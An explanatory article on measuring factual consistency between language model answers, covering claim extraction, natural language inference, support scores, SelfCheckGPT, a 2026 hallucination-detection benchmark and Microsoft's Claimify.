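# Checking factual consistency between two language model answers by claim detection and entailment

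## How two answers are compared claim by claim

A language model usually words its answer differently each time it is asked the same question, and answers vary even more across models or languages. Most of this variation is harmless, but two answers can also share nearly every word and disagree about a date or a dose. A factual consistency check automatically tests whether two answers to the same question state the same facts.

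Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, give an example of why comparing two answers is useful. They took 270 requests for security and privacy advice from real conversations and put each request to five models ten times. One request asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, makes a site safe. Two of Claude Opus 4.7's answers to it scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality, but one described two guarantees, encryption and validation of the site's domain, while the other described encryption as the only guarantee. A user who saw just one of these answers would have had little reason to doubt it.

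Methods in this field extract the factual claims from one answer and test whether the other answer supports them. A factual claim is a statement that evidence can show to be true or false, unlike an opinion, a question or an instruction. The test is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

### Why comparing the words fails

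The crudest comparison is exact match, which counts two answers as agreeing only if they are the same string of characters. This is workable for answers of a word or two. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, used it on fill-in-the-blank prompts with LLaMA, Atlas and some older models. It catches a model that gives Edinburgh as the painter Anne Redpath's place of death under one phrasing and London under another. But the permitted birthplaces included both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model that gave first one and then the other was counted as inconsistent even though the two answers are compatible. Exact match does not work for paragraphs, since two written independently will almost never be identical.

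Word overlap is the next method to try, and it was the standard one for years. *WILSON* (2026), a paper on generating diagnostic text in pathology, clearly explains what the usual measures count. BLEU-4, which comes from machine translation, takes runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words and calculates, for each length, the share that also occurs in the reference text. It then combines the four shares by a geometric mean and applies a penalty for brevity. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words in any order. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. None of them measures meaning, and BLEU-4 falls towards zero on long texts unless one closely copies the other.

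A five-word sentence is enough to see the trouble. Compare "Marie Curie died in 1934" with "Marie Curie died in 1935". They share four words out of five, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L both come to 0.80. Now compare the first sentence with "Her death came in 1934". Only two words match and both scores drop to 0.40. By this reckoning the contradiction is twice as similar as the paraphrase. (BLEU-4, without smoothing, gives the paraphrase zero, because the two sentences have no run of three words in common.)

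Word overlap is also an unreliable measure for longer answers. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes a system that topped the public leaderboard for paragraph-length answers, then shows that the leaderboard's ROUGE-L score is a poor measure of answer quality. In one example, a human-written reference answer about shielding electronics scored 18.6 out of 100, while an answer to an unrelated question about internet "fast lanes", picked at random from the training data, scored 19.4. The system also outscored the human reference answers overall, yet human judges preferred the reference answers by 68% to 14% in one setting and 72% to 17% in another.

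More recent results are more mixed. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected answers from seven models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and correlated automatic scores with human ratings. ROUGE-L reached an average correlation of 0.56 on WikiEval, a set of factual questions with closed-ended answers. Its correlation was only 0.11 on ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and have several correct answers, and it was close to useless on the open-ended questions of ANTIQUE. Word overlap can therefore work passably when there is more or less one way to answer. Measures of this type also tended to give longer answers lower scores, regardless of their content.

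Embeddings are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. BERTScore, the best-known measure of this kind, compares these lists instead of words, which deals with synonyms. It does much less about contradictions, because two contradictory claims are usually about the same thing and differ in a single detail. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that embedding distance can place such claims close together. Kim and colleagues inspected 50 pairs of answers under two embedding-based measures and under entailment, and entailment matched their own judgement best. The sample was small, but they chose entailment mainly because it captures logical contradiction, which was the failure they cared about.

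### Finding the claims

A claim-by-claim check has four steps. Claim detection identifies which sentences or parts of an answer state factual claims. Claim extraction rewrites them as short, standalone statements. A natural language inference (NLI) test then compares each statement with the other answer, and the last step combines the results into a score.

Claims need to be extracted from an answer because a single sentence usually holds several facts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information in each sentence that ChatGPT wrote in biographies, and 40% of those sentences mixed supported with unsupported information. A single verdict on such a sentence either rejects the supported information or accepts the unsupported information. They instead check "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information.

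In practice, a language model extracts the claims by following written instructions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives typical ones. Each claim must be objectively verifiable, which rules out judgements and opinions, and must not break down into smaller facts. It must also be a complete sentence with its pronouns resolved, so "She won again in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911". The instructions also ask for claims regardless of whether they are true. This is essential because the check can't detect false statements that the model corrected or dropped during extraction.

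Other extractors count different things as claims. The template in *LongDPO* (2025) leaves out introductions, transitions, summaries and inferences, while the one in *GRADE* (2025) also includes beliefs and opinions. The same answer can therefore yield a longer or shorter list depending on the extraction instructions, which affects every score computed from that list.

### Entailment, contradiction, neutral

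In NLI, the text taken as given is the premise and the statement being tested is the hypothesis. The label is entailment if a person who accepted the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if they would conclude that it is false, and neutral if they could conclude neither. This is looser than entailment in formal logic, because the person can use ordinary background knowledge and the hypothesis only has to be almost certainly true.

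The way people wrote the training data shows what the labels mean. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false, since the dogs cannot run and sit at once. The corpus has about 570,000 pairs. Where five people labelled the same pair, all five agreed 58% of the time and at least three agreed 98% of the time. Agreement was lowest on neutral, which means that people find it harder to tell when a claim is left open than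 when it is contradicted.

A contradiction also depends on both texts being about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues imagine two sentences that each report the sinking of a boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. Two answers to one question usually avoid this problem because the question fixes the subject. For example, two answers about when Marie Curie died refer to the same person and the same event. The problem returns when answers mention "a study" or "one patient" without saying which one.

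Each comparison uses the whole of one answer as the premise and a single claim from the other as the hypothesis. The result depends on which answer is the premise. "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" entails "Curie won a Nobel Prize", but the second sentence does not entail the first. A detailed answer will therefore support nearly everything in a vague one but get little support in return.

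Some systems run the entailment test in both directions on smaller units. *A Reference-Free Score* pairs claims one to one and sets the distance between two claims at 1 minus the average of the two entailment probabilities. The distance is near 0 for a perfect paraphrase, near 1 for a contradiction, and around 0.5 when one claim is just more specific than the other. Kim and colleagues quoted sentences from each answer instead of extracting claims, then compared the lists of sentences in both directions for all 45 pairs of ten answers.

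### The support score

The fraction at the centre of the method comes from FActScore. Min and colleagues defined a text's score as the share of its atomic facts that a knowledge source supports. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check each fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could use a search engine, 71.5%.

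Nothing in that fraction requires the source to be Wikipedia. If the other answer takes its place, the result is the support score, the share of one answer's claims that the other answer entails:

S(A, B) = (number of A's claims that B entails) ÷ (number of A's claims)

With the answers swapped it becomes:

S(B, A) = (number of B's claims that A entails) ÷ (number of B's claims)

*Found in Translation* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) made this substitution and swap to compare a model's answers in different languages. The comparison needs both directions because an answer made up of a few vague, safe statements gets a high support score while leaving out most of what the other answer contains. Min and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their own measure. One of their examples is a short biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but never explains how she got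 back into the line of succession and became queen.

The usual way to combine the two directions is the harmonic mean, which gives the two-way consistency:

C(A, B) = 2 × S(A, B) × S(B, A) ÷ (S(A, B) + S(B, A))

The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs. If one answer makes five claims and the other makes only one of those five, the support scores are 0.20 and 1.00. Their ordinary average is 0.60, which is high given that the second answer omits four of the first answer's five claims. Their harmonic mean is 0.33. The two support scores correspond to precision and recall in information retrieval, and their harmonic mean corresponds to the F1 score. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to compare an answer with facts taken from retrieved documents.

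### Two answers about Marie Curie

Suppose someone asks two models for a short biography of Marie Curie. According to answer A, she was born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, and died in 1934. It also describes her as inspiring. Answer B gives the same birthplace, birth year and physics prize, but omits the chemistry prize and gives 1935 as the year of her death.

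"She is inspiring" is an opinion, so claim detection drops it. That leaves five claims in A and four in B.

| | Answer A | Answer B | A's claim, with B as premise | B's claim, with A as premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | Warsaw | Warsaw | entailment | entailment |
| Year of birth | 1867 | 1867 | entailment | entailment |
| Nobel Prize in Physics | 1903 | 1903 | entailment | entailment |
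| Nobel Prize in Chemistry | 1911 | absent | neutral | no claim to test |
| Year of death | 1934 | 1935 | contradiction | contradiction |

B supports three of A's five claims, so S(A, B) = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. A supports three of B's four claims, so S(B, A) = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The two-way consistency is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35, or 0.67.

B does not support two of A's claims, for different reasons. The chemistry prize is an omission, because B does not mention it. The year of death is a contradiction, so at least one of the answers must be wrong. The score does not distinguish omissions from contradictions. If we replace the death date in B with the statement that Curie had two daughters, B still makes four claims, of which A supports three, and B still supports three of A's five. The score remains 0.67, although the answers no longer contradict each other.

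The instructions to the checking model often build in this merging. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) uses two labels, supported and not supported, and counts explicit contradiction as not supported. Keeping the third label takes little extra work. Jafari and colleagues kept it when they tested six models, including Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, against retrieved evidence. Claims that the evidence merely failed to support far outnumbered those it contradicted. Contradictions were most common in biographies, where errors tend to be wrong years. When the main concern is conflicting answers, the contradiction rate is therefore worth reporting as well, because a support score alone can hide a few contradictions among many omissions.

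The score also depends on how the extractor splits the text into claims, even when the answers themselves stay the same. If it had left "born in Warsaw in 1867" as one claim in A, A would have four claims, two of them supported, and S(A, B) would fall from 0.60 to 0.50.

### What the fraction takes for granted

Min and colleagues listed three assumptions behind their score: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact carries equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold fairly well there. A second model answer is a less suitable source because it may well contradict itself. The verdict on a claim then depends on which of the answer's sentences the checker gives more weight.

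Weighting all facts equally is also doubtful. In the example above, Curie's second Nobel Prize counts for as much as her place of birth. Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each reference fact for relevance to the question and importance to the topic, then weight the facts by these ratings. This seems closer to how a reader would judge an omission, but it relies on another set of model judgements.

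Individual verdicts are sometimes wrong too. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version of their score, which came within two percentage points of the human score when they used the best variant for each system, though they note that it is not perfect on individual facts. Errors can cancel out over thousands of facts, but two short answers contain too few claims to rely on this. If one answer has five claims, a single wrong verdict shifts its support score by 0.20.

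All of these rest on a larger assumption, the core-content assumption, that an answer's factual claims are its essential content. Comparing the claims amounts to comparing the answers only if this is true. Papers seldom argue for the assumption, but their instructions reflect it. *GRADE* tells its checking model to judge only the "core factual content" and to ignore style, tone, attitude and figurative language.

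That assumption is reasonable enough for a short life of Marie Curie, but it leaves out a good deal of the answers to many other questions. "See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days" is an instruction, so a strict extractor discards it, although it may be the most useful line in the answer. Caveats can be lost when the extractor turns "this may help some people" into "this helps". Tone and emphasis are lost too. If one answer opens with a dangerous side effect and another mentions it only in the last paragraph, their lists of claims will be the same. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in two answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro about file permissions in Linux. Both gave the same default settings, but only one went on to recommend stricter settings for private data. A user who followed the other would have ended up with a less secure computer, even though the facts agreed. One can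 measure how much of a typical answer the assumption misses, as a study of health answers in four languages has tried to do.

### Agreement, faithfulness and truth

Agreement between two answers is easy to confuse with faithfulness and truth. An answer is faithful if it sticks to the source document the model had to work from, and true if it describes the world correctly. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency. "Factual consistency" often means that a summary is faithful to the document it summarises.

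NLI can check both agreement and faithfulness, because only the premise changes. Checking whether a claim is true requires outside evidence. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses separate prompts for faithfulness and correctness. With the first, a model receives a passage of a response and the content of a source, and labels their relation as entailment, contradiction or neutral. With the second, it receives a single claim and rates its correctness from 1 to 5.

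The Curie answers can differ in each of these ways. Curie died in 1934, so A is right and B is wrong, but the two-way score of 0.67 doesn't show which answer contains the error. If both models had worked from an encyclopedia entry that misprinted the year of her death as 1935, B's date would be false but faithful to the entry, while A's would be true but unfaithful. If A had instead made the same mistake as B, B would support four of A's five claims and A would support all four of B's. Making A's correct answer wrong would therefore raise the two-way consistency from 0.67 to 0.89.

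Something similar happens in real data. Of the five models Kim and colleagues tested, Llama 4 Scout answered consistently on the most prompts, 263 of 270, but had the lowest average quality, 6.71 out of 10. GPT-5.5 was consistent on 262 prompts and averaged 8.67.

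## SelfCheckGPT: testing each sentence against resampled answers

Disagreement between a model's answers to the same question can show that part of an answer is false, though agreement does not show that it is true. In 2023, Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales of the University of Cambridge used this idea to build SelfCheckGPT, which detects invented facts. SelfCheckGPT made NLI between a model's own answers a common test, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer detectors.

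Suppose we ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If the model has learned that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, nearly every answer will give Warsaw as her birthplace. If it hasn't learned where some minor politician was born, it will usually name a plausible town anyway, and the town will tend to change from one answer to the next. So when the additional answers, called resampled answers, contradict a statement in the original answer, the model probably made that statement up.

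SelfCheckGPT does not need an encyclopedia or search engine. It also does not need the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, which companies often do not release. It misses falsehoods that the model has learned as firmly as facts, because these will appear in every resampled answer.

### How the NLI version works

SelfCheckGPT has several versions, which differ only in how they compare the original answer with the resampled ones. The NLI version, added later, splits the original answer into sentences and pairs each sentence, as the hypothesis, with each whole resampled answer, as the premise. With 8 sentences and 20 resampled answers, there are 160 pairs to test.

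The classifier is DeBERTa-v3-large, a fairly small language model trained on labelled NLI pairs. For each pair it produces three raw scores, or logits, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. SelfCheckGPT discards the neutral logit and turns the other two into a probability of contradiction. If e is the entailment logit and c the contradiction logit, then

P = exp(c) ÷ (exp(e) + exp(c))

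The score of a sentence is the average of this probability over all N resampled answers:

Score = (P₁ + P₂ + ... + P_N) ÷ N

A score near 0 means the resampled answers support the sentence, and a score near 1 means they contradict it. This is the reverse of the support score, where higher is better.

Suppose SelfCheckGPT compares a sentence with three resampled answers. The first contradicts the sentence, with e = −1 and c = 3, so P = exp(3) ÷ (exp(−1) + exp(3)) ≈ 0.98. The other two support it, with e = 3 and c = −1, so P ≈ 0.02 for each. The sentence's score is the average, (0.98 + 0.02 + 0.02) ÷ 3 = 0.34, which is roughly the share of resampled answers that contradict it.

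Context7's *SelfCheckGPT*, a copy of the documentation for the system's code, includes an example with actual classifier output. One of the two sentences in the original answer gives Michael Alan Weiner's date of birth and describes him as an American radio host. Two of the three resampled answers repeat this sentence word for word, while the third describes him as a Canadian born in 1960. The original sentence scores 0.334.

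The other sentence says that he hosts *The Savage Nation*, and it scores 0.975. One resampled answer calls the programme *The Savage Country*, another says he works at *The New York Times*, and the third mentions a doctorate from MIT but no programme. For three probabilities to average 0.975, each must be above 0.92, so even the answer that mentions no programme counted as a near-certain contradiction, a risk that comes with discarding the neutral logit. Weiner, better known as Michael Savage, did host *The Savage Nation*, so a true sentence can get close to the worst possible score, although the example is only meant to show how to run the code.

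### The test on biographies

Manakul, Liusie and Gales used GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) to write 238 passages about people with Wikipedia biographies, and drew 20 resampled answers for each passage. Annotators checked the 1,908 sentences in the original passages and labelled 516 as accurate, 631 as having minor inaccuracies and 761 as having major ones. Sentences with minor inaccuracies contained some false information but were still on topic. In total, 73% of the sentences contained errors.

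SelfCheckGPT measured how well each version found inaccurate sentences by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, and recall is the share of inaccurate sentences that are flagged. The area summarises precision across all levels of recall, on a scale to 100. Random guessing scores 73.0, the percentage of sentences that are inaccurate. The paper repeated the measurement for finding accurate sentences, where guessing scores 27.0. For whole passages, it averaged the sentence scores and correlated the result with the annotators' labels.

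| Version | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Single-word frequencies | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| NLI | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Prompted GPT-3.5 | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

The NLI version clearly beat the BERTScore, question-answering and single-word versions. It also beat the best score computed from GPT-3's own word probabilities, which reached 87.5 on inaccurate sentences. Only the version that prompted GPT-3.5 to judge whether each resampled answer supported the sentence did better, by a small margin. That version is expensive to run because it needs a call to a large model for every pair of sentence and resampled answer.

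The 92.5 is less impressive than it looks because so many of the sentences were wrong. A harder task, which excluded entirely invented passages, was to find only the sentences with major errors. The NLI version scored 45.2 on it, slightly below BERTScore's 46.0 but above the 29.7 from guessing. It was good at detecting faulty sentences but much less good at judging how serious their errors were.

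### What a whole sentence hides

SelfCheckGPT has no claim detection step, so it tests every sentence of the original answer, whether or not the sentence states a fact. An opinion such as "She remains an inspiration to young scientists" still gets a contradiction score, which depends on whether the resampled answers happen to praise Curie in similar terms.

SelfCheckGPT also gives a sentence with several facts just one score. If the resampled answers disagreed only about Weiner's date of birth, the score would go up for the whole sentence, including his nationality and occupation. Later systems such as Claimify extract separate claims first.

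The test also runs in only one direction, with the resampled answers always as premises, so SelfCheckGPT does not detect what the original answer left out. This is reasonable for a method meant to detect invented facts.

### Provoking a contradiction

Resampling a whole answer is a rather wasteful way to test one fact, because many of the new answers will not mention it. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, instead had the model write a second version of each sentence. They collected 360 encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects from Wikipedia, with GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B each writing three per subject.

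For each sentence, a small extraction program picked out facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "He / was born / on August 15, 1955". The researchers deleted the object, gave the same model the rest of the fact and the text that came before the sentence, and asked it to write a new sentence that filled the gap. This example is about the computer scientist William T. Freeman, who was born in 1957. ChatGPT first gave the year as 1955 and then as 1960.

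A language model then read both sentences in context, explained whether they contradicted each other, and answered yes or no. This is close to NLI, but with entailment and neutral merged into "no". An irrelevant second sentence therefore does no harm, unlike the answer about Weiner's doctorate. With ChatGPT as the judge, asking for an explanation first, rather than just a yes or no, raised the share of contradictions found in ChatGPT's text from 65% to 83%, with almost the same precision.

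According to human annotators, the method produced at least one contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, 19.0% of Llama 2's and 22.9% of Vicuna's. Each contradiction is between a sentence in the description and a second sentence that was never part of it, so these figures don't measure how often a description contradicts itself. They also depend heavily on the prompt. When the researchers had ChatGPT simply continue the text from the same point, they got contradictions for only 5.1% of sentences, because the new sentence was often about something else. When they asked it to rephrase the original sentence, the figure was 0.2%.

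ChatGPT did fairly well as the automatic judge of these pairs. Depending on which of the four models wrote the text, 73% to 84% of the contradictions it reported were real, and it found 80% to 89% of the real contradictions. Results varied more with the judge than with the model that wrote the text. On ChatGPT's text, Llama 2 found 46% of the contradictions and Vicuna only 25%. In one case Vicuna reported no contradiction between a birth in Nebraska and a birth in California, giving as one reason that both are US states. GPT-4 found 82% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text but 66% of those in its own, which Mündler and colleagues attribute to the subtler differences between GPT-4's sentences.

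When the judge finds a real contradiction, keeping the more plausible sentence often would not help, because both sentences were wrong in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. Checking online would not always help either, since the annotators could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or the wider web. Like SelfCheckGPT, the method also misses errors that the model repeats every time.

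Mündler and colleagues report that their detector did much better than SelfCheckGPT, both at finding contradictory pairs and at finding false sentences with 20 alternatives to compare. However, they compared it only with the single-word, BERTScore and question-answering versions, the three weakest in the biography test, so we can't tell from this result whether it beats the NLI version. Their detector also used 79 times as many tokens (the word pieces that models process) as writing the description did.

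### SelfCheckGPT in a 2026 benchmark

The biography test used one model, now long out of date, and one kind of text. Li, Fang and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT much more broadly in *OpenHalDet* (June 2026), which compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, mathematics and code. The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer correct or hallucinated by comparing it with reference answers.

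Their NLI version differs from the original in ways that affect the scores. It uses 5 resampled answers instead of 20 and an older classifier, RoBERTa-large. It also keeps all three labels when it calculates the probability of contradiction. The biggest change is in how it scores a whole answer. The original averages the scores of all the sentences, whereas this version takes the score of the worst one:

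Answer score = the highest sentence score in the answer

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, nine of which score 0.05 and one 0.90. The average is 0.14, which looks harmless, but the worst-sentence rule gives 0.90. This rule suits a benchmark in which a single false statement can make the whole answer a hallucination. However, one classifier error is enough to give a good answer a high score, and such an error is more likely in a long answer because there are more sentences to classify.

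Li and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The table gives the average AUROC over all tasks for the NLI version and three other detectors. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own wording. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise false answers from the model's internal activations.

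| Model that wrote the answers | SelfCheckGPT, NLI | SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

NLI does not have the clear lead over BERTScore here that it had in the biography test. It is slightly ahead on the Qwen models and slightly behind on the Llama models. Perplexity, which needs no resampled answers, beats NLI on three of the four models. SAPLMA performs best on all four, but it needs labelled training data and access to the model's internals. NLI is still a reasonable choice when only the text of the answers is available, and it did better on all four models than asking the model how confident it was.

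Scores differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, the NLI version scored between 0.83 and 0.92, and with Llama 3.1 8B it was the best of all the detectors. On TheoremQA, whose questions require a scientific or mathematical theorem, it scored between 0.50 and 0.56, hardly better than chance. It did not do much better on code. This fits the original reasoning, which was about facts that a model either knows or makes up. Two correct programs can look quite different, and a classifier trained on pairs of English sentences has little basis for comparing them.

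Even on TriviaQA, the method may not carry over to stronger models. In a smaller experiment, the NLI version scored 0.72 with Llama 3.3 70B, against 0.92 with Llama 3.1 8B. Perhaps the larger model repeats its remaining errors consistently, so resampling can't expose them, but the benchmark does not test this explanation. All of these models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

Some of the weakest results may also be too high, because Li and colleagues choose the direction of each score on the test data, so a detector that ranks answers the wrong way round can still score above 0.5. The labels come from a model and include its mistakes. Because most of the tasks call for short answers or a single label for the whole response, the benchmark is less informative about long biographies, the case SelfCheckGPT was designed for.

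SelfCheckGPT is also slow. Li and colleagues timed the detectors on four datasets with Llama 3.2 3B. The NLI version took 441 seconds for up to 100 answers and perplexity took 4.5 seconds, though their AUROCs were almost identical at 0.77. The NLI test took only about 0.05 seconds per answer, and generating the five resampled answers took nearly all the rest of the time.

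## Claimify: deciding which sentences state facts

Unlike SelfCheckGPT, Claimify, a system from Microsoft Research, first identifies the sentences that state facts and then rewrites their factual content as short claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) explain how it works in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* and compare it with five other methods. They built it for fact-checking against evidence from a search engine, but comparing two answers also requires a list of such claims.

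### From a sentence to a list of claims

Claimify takes a question and its answer and splits the answer into sentences. A language model then processes each sentence in three stages, called Selection, Disambiguation and Decomposition. At each stage, the model's input includes the sentence, the question and up to five preceding sentences. During Selection, it also includes the next five sentences, because some sentences only introduce the facts that follow.

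The selection stage identifies factual content. One sentence in the test data was about an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. The model removed the subjective phrase "mind blowing" and kept the figure. It discarded other sentences completely, such as a prediction that regenerative medicine could revolutionise transplantation and a suggestion to take public transport. An opinion can be kept if the sentence attributes it to someone, because one can check, for example, whether some economists expect costs to double. Claimify runs this stage three times and keeps a sentence if at least two runs find verifiable content.

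Disambiguation deals with sentences that have more than one meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the model an example about an invented company: "At the time, he led the company's operations and finance teams." The question asks about TurboCorp, and the preceding text says John Smith moved into management in 2010. Readers would agree on what the sentence means, so the model should rewrite it as "In 2010, John Smith led TurboCorp's operations and finance teams."

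If readers would probably not agree on what a sentence means, Claimify rejects it. Microsoft's post introducing the system, *Claimify*, gives an example from an answer about emerging markets. One sentence reported a UN finding that contaminated water had made many people ill in Derna, Libya, "highlighting the need for improved water management". The context did not show whether the UN had called for better water management or the writer had added that conclusion. Claimify dropped the whole sentence, even though the finding about illness was clear. Such rejections were fairly rare, at 2.4% of sentences with DeepSeek-V3, 3.2% with GPT-4o and 5.4% with Mistral Large.

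Decomposition splits what is left into standalone claims. The same answer had a long sentence about inflation in Argentina, which Claimify turned into five claims:

- Argentina has rampant inflation.
- Monthly inflation there has reached 25.5%.
- Inflation has made many goods unobtainable.
- It has sharply lowered the value of the currency.
- It has caused severe economic hardship.

(The actual claims each name Argentina.) A simpler prompt extracted only three claims from this sentence, omitting the hardship and the fact that inflation had caused the currency to fall. Claimify's list isn't perfect either, since "rampant" is arguably as subjective as "mind blowing".

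When a claim needs information from elsewhere in the answer, Claimify can add it in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark the words the model inferred, which are more likely to be wrong than words from the sentence itself.

### A factual claim need not be worth checking

Claim detection began as a tool for journalists, who cannot check everything a politician says. Much of the early work therefore focused on "check-worthy" claims, meaning factual claims whose truth matters to the public.

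Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, separated whether a sentence makes a factual claim from whether the claim is worth checking. They collected 23,533 sentences spoken by candidates in US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016 and had people label each one. About 66% were labeled non-factual, such as "I think the Head Start program is a great program". Another 10% were factual but unimportant, such as "I was Governor of Georgia for four years", and 24% were factual and check-worthy, such as a claim about how much Texas spends on uninsured people. The best annotators could skip sentences they were unsure about, and at least one of them skipped roughly one sentence in five.

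Comparing two answers requires the broader category, because they can disagree about facts of little public interest. For example, one biography might say that a politician was governor for four years and another might say eight.

People also disagree widely about which claims are worth checking. Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues (2019), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates*, looked at which of 5,415 sentences from the 2016 debates nine news and fact-checking organisations had chosen to examine. At least one organisation chose 880 of the sentences, but only 388 were chosen by two or more, and only one by all nine. This partly reflects editorial choice, since none of the organisations was trying to check every claim. Labels can also be inconsistent within a single transcript. *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check* (2020) points out that one dataset marks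 Donald Trump's "I was against the war in Iraq" as check-worthy but not "I did not support the war in Iraq", seven lines earlier. If claims are labelled this inconsistently, a fact that both answers state could end up on only one answer's list of claims.

Asking people only whether a sentence is checkable makes the task easier, but they still disagree. In *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues tried this with Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Eighty volunteers sorted sentences from political television programmes into seven categories, including quantities, predictions, laws, personal experience and "not a claim". Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.46 for the seven categories. Merging the categories into "claim" and "not a claim" raised it to 0.70 when only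 quantities counted as claims (with predictions and personal experience set aside), and to 0.53 when predictions, laws and statements about causes counted too.

The most common disagreement by far was between "not a claim" and "other type of claim", a category that included quotations and voting records. The researchers treated the whole "other" category as non-claims, partly because of this disagreement and partly because Full Fact seldom wrote about such claims. The labels therefore again depended partly on a judgement about importance, and "She just lost a parliamentary vote" counted as a non-claim although anyone could look it up.

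Majer and Šnajder (2024), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, list agreement figures for several later datasets. For factual claims, agreement was 0.69 in political speeches and 0.75 in tweets about COVID-19. For check-worthiness, it was 0.70 in the same tweets, 0.47 in a set of environmental claims and about 0.41 in news about COVID-19. Factuality seems easier to judge than check-worthiness, though the comparison is rough because the datasets use different measures of agreement.

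Claimify's only criterion is whether a claim is factual. To test it, Metropolitansky and Larson needed human labels for 6,490 sentences. Agreement among their three annotators, one of whom was an author of the paper, began at an alpha of 0.44. After two practice rounds with discussion, it rose to 0.72 overall and 0.86 on the 82% of sentences where both annotators felt confident. Practice evidently helps, though it may also teach annotators to share one team's view of what counts as factual.

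### What counts as a good extraction

Metropolitansky and Larson judge an extractor by three criteria, the first of which is that the source text entails every extracted claim. Suppose the text says that cars and trucks together are the largest source of greenhouse gases from transport. Splitting this into one claim about cars and another about trucks produces two claims that the text doesn't entail.

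Coverage means that the claims include all the verifiable information and leave out the rest. The example in the Claimify paper is a sentence that calls the American flag iconic and says it has 50 stars and 13 stripes. One extractor returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes". A better one returns the two numbers. A comparison of answers that used the vague version would miss a contradiction with an answer that gives the flag 48 stars, because 48 is also "numerous".

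The last criterion is that claims keep the context they need. Microsoft gives the example of a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization (WTO) has supported trade barriers when member countries failed to meet their obligations. Without that condition, the claim looks false, because plenty of evidence shows that the WTO tries to reduce trade barriers.

How much context a claim needs is hard to define in general, so Metropolitansky and Larson test whether the missing context matters. A model writes a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, and the researchers search for evidence on both versions and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the original claim left out something important. They also count it as a failure if both versions are supported but the evidence for the original does not support the fuller version.

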